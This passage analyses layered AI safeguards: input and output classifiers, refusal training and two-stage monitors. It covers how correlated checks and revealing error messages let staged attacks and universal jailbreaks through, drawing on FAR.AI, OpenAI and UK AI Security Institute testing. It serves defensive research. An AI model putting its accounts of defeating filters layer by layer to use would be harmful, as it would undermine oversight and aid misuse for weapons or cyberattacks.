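The correlated checks let through about 43 times as many attacks. Testing each check separately might not reveal the problem. The second check could miss 70 percent of the attacks that passed the first check, but only 7.5 percent of the attacks that the first check caught. Its miss rate across all attacks would then be:

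0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 7.5% = 20%

A developer who tested this check alone would see the same 20 percent as in the independent case. To find out how much the check adds, the developer has to test it on attacks that the earlier checks missed.

Even if only 0.16 percent of attempts succeed, someone who keeps trying is likely to get through. In 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9984¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 80 percent. Against the correlated checks, an attacker needs only 23 attempts for the same chance. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a filter that blocks a message will usually block an exact copy of it.

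Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If a company bans accounts after 20 attempts, an attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is about 3 percent with the independent checks and 76 percent with the correlated ones. Attackers can open new accounts, so the company also has to recognise those who return after a ban.

Every extra check that can block an answer also adds false alarms. If four independent checks each block 1 percent of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent. So if a check mostly catches attacks that the others would have caught anyway, the protection it adds may not justify the harmless requests it blocks.

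### Why checks miss the same attacks

Developers often use one model for several checks, or build different checks from the same model. If that model can't interpret a disguise, every check that depends on the model may fail.

Safeguards trained on the same data can also miss the same attacks. If a developer uses one collection of attacks to train both the model's refusals and its filters, a kind of attack missing from the collection could get past both. Anthropic generated the training data for its original input and output classifiers from one set of written rules, so a danger the rules left out would have been missing from both classifiers' training.

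With search, the same web page can cause more than one safeguard to fail. In Nawal and colleagues' experiments, relevant pages made most models less likely to refuse harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 less likely to detect them. The experiments don't show how often both safeguards fail on the same request.

A single setting can also disable several safeguards at once. In one case, Anthropic's contractor traffic lost both its classifiers and the logging that might have revealed the problem sooner.

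Error messages can remove much of the benefit of having several checks, even when the checks fail independently. With the four independent checks from the earlier example, an attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs an average of 625 attempts to succeed (1 divided by 0.0016). If the error message reveals which check blocked the attempt, the attacker can work on one check at a time. In the best case for the attacker, each check then takes an average of five attempts, for a total of 20.

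Developers still need to find out why their filters block harmless messages. The reason codes in Microsoft's service help with this, and developers can record them without showing them to users.

### A layered defence under attack

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to build and attack a layered defence. The defence combined an input filter, a model trained to refuse harmful requests and an output filter. The researchers tried several open filters, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. To their surprise, the best filter was Gemma 2, an ordinary language model prompted with a few examples.

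The defence did well against three existing kinds of attack. The strongest, which rewords requests persuasively, never succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. It succeeded on some requests from StrongREJECT, many of which have harmless uses as well as harmful ones, so a reworded version can look innocent. FAR.AI considers the ClearHarm result a better indication of the risk from weapons.

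A staged attack, which targeted the layers one at a time, succeeded 71 percent of the time on ClearHarm when the attackers could see which layer had blocked them, and 33 percent when they developed the attack on a different system. The earlier result of zero was therefore poor evidence of how well the defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

The researchers advise developers to give every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which check blocked them. They also recommend keeping the models used as production filters separate from publicly available ones, and testing the whole system with attacks designed to get past several layers, which ordinary test sets don't contain.

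A chatbot that shows its answer while writing it can't easily make every refusal look the same. If the answer stops halfway, the user can tell that the request got past the input filter. The chatbot could hide this by holding back the answer until every check has finished, but then everyone would have to wait.

The test defence had an advantage over commercial products because FAR.AI let it wrongly flag up to 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than most companies could accept. But its models were probably much smaller than commercial ones, and its filters hadn't had the extensive training that Anthropic gives its classifiers. The tests also covered only English requests about weapons. The 71 percent figure shows that layered defences can fail badly, but it isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

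### The two-stage monitor in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a layered defence for a product that browses websites and runs code. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with biological weapons, blocked the product from visiting certain sites associated with illegal or harmful activity, and scanned conversations for signs that it should ban a user.

A two-stage monitor, similar to GPT-6 Astra's, checks the user's messages, the model's tool calls and the final answer. The first stage, a fast classifier, passes anything about biology to the second, a reasoning model. OpenAI doesn't list the returned web pages as a separate item, so it is unclear whether the monitor checks them before the model reads them.

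Two stages of this kind don't work like two separate safeguards, because the monitor blocks only what both stages flag. A miss at either stage lets the content through. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96.0 percent of content about biology, and the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of dangerous content. If both rates applied to the same attacks and the misses were independent, the monitor as a whole would catch:

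0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 80%

The monitor therefore misses more attacks than either stage would on its own, but it raises far fewer false alarms than the fast classifier alone, which would block every conversation about biology. The 80 percent is only a rough figure, because OpenAI made the reasoning model's test harder by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

The model's refusal training, by contrast, is a separate layer, since a refusal can stop an attack even if the monitor misses it. On challenging prompts from biology experts, the model gave a safe response 87.9 percent of the time without the monitor. If the monitor then missed 20 percent of the remaining attacks, about 2.4 percent would get through:

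0.121 × 0.20 ≈ 2.4%

The true figure could be higher, because when the model wrongly treats a request as ordinary research, the monitor may do the same.

The monitor checks each turn at several points, so it has several chances to catch an attack. But the same two models make the decision each time, so their misses are probably correlated. FAR.AI tested the product for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that got past some layers but not all. OpenAI acknowledges that the product relies heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a "single point of failure". FAR.AI still found the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

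Failures can also carry over from one product to another. The UK AI Security Institute first tested OpenAI's o3 model with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, it found seven universal jailbreaks that later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The testers could read the monitor's private reasoning and its policy, so they could find weaknesses more easily than an ordinary user could.

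OpenAI also ran one of the few published safeguard tests in which the model could browse the web. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous help with biology from the product, using tools in every conversation. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content. We can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because the testers submitted only selected conversations.

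Some of the product's other safeguards don't depend on a classifier. For example, the product asks for confirmation before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and fixed rules limit its network access when it runs code. A disguise that fools a language model has no effect on a fixed rule, so these safeguards are less likely to fail along with the monitor. But confirmation protects only an honest user from a hostile web page, because a user who is trying to get forbidden material will agree when asked.

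The checks also don't cover everything the user can see. OpenAI says forbidden information may briefly appear in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even when the monitor blocks the final answer. The company doesn't expect these fragments to contain enough detail to cause harm. That is plausible for a complicated biological project, but a fragment could be enough if the user wants only a name or an address.

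### GPT-5.6 and later models

By July 2026, OpenAI was explicitly trying to keep its safeguards from failing on the same attacks. Its GPT-5.6 card says the company trains the model to refuse biological requests separately from its classifiers and its later account checks, to "decorrelate our safeguards".

The first stage of the monitor also changed in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which use a classifier that reads the model's activations alongside an updated version of the older classifier. If either flags a conversation, the reasoning model examines it, so an attack has to get past both classifiers to avoid this second stage. The reasoning model still keeps false alarms down.

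OpenAI reports how often the whole monitor caught dangerous content on a deliberately difficult test. The last row of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Result | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught from the prompt | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Caught from the answer | 89.7 | 79.8 |
| Caught overall | 94.8 | 80.6 |
| Missed overall | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| Expected misses if the two checks were independent | 1.3 | 5.1 |

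OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the overall rates are higher than the separate ones, so they can't be averages. They probably count anything the monitor caught at either point. If so, attacks got past both checks about four times as often as they would have if the checks were independent.

In cybersecurity, the answer check missed 20.2 percent of all test cases, but it missed about 77 percent (19.4 ÷ 25.1) of the cases that the prompt check had missed. That is worse than the 70 percent in the invented example. Checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share of cases caught by only 0.8 percentage points. In biology, the answer check missed about 42 percent of the cases that the prompt check had missed, so adding it to the prompt check helped considerably more.

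Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because OpenAI included borderline cases that would be hard for any check. The figures also compare two checks by the same monitor, so they don't show whether separate training has made the monitor better at catching attacks that get past the model's refusals, which was OpenAI's aim.

That question has become more important because OpenAI now relies slightly less on the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 percent of severe biological requests, down from 95.8 percent for GPT-5.5, but it answered 98.9 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7 percent. This is a good trade if the monitor catches the extra unsafe answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models on its test refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk requests, far more than Sol did, by combining safeguards in the model with safeguards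 around it.

The monitor has become stricter in cybersecurity. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. To reduce inconvenience to honest users, ChatGPT lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

OpenAI is more concerned about a method that works repeatedly than about a single answer getting through. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 95 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, a project of 100 exchanges would have a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of never being stopped. A universal jailbreak undermines this argument because a method that works on one exchange will probably work on the next.

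OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. Unlike the disguises in Anthropic's tests, this jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0 percent at first and zero after OpenAI made further changes.

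The zero applies only to that attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects to find similar ones. Its testers could see the classifiers' decisions and the reasoning model's chain of thought in real time. FAR.AI advises developers to hide this kind of feedback, and an attacker without it would probably need longer.

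OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the updated GPT-5.6 models released in August. For GPT-6 Astra, it again combined trained refusals, classifiers around the model and detection after the conversation. Reusing a design lets OpenAI apply lessons from one model to the next. But seven jailbreaks that worked on o3 also worked on ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI should probably also test old attacks on each new model.
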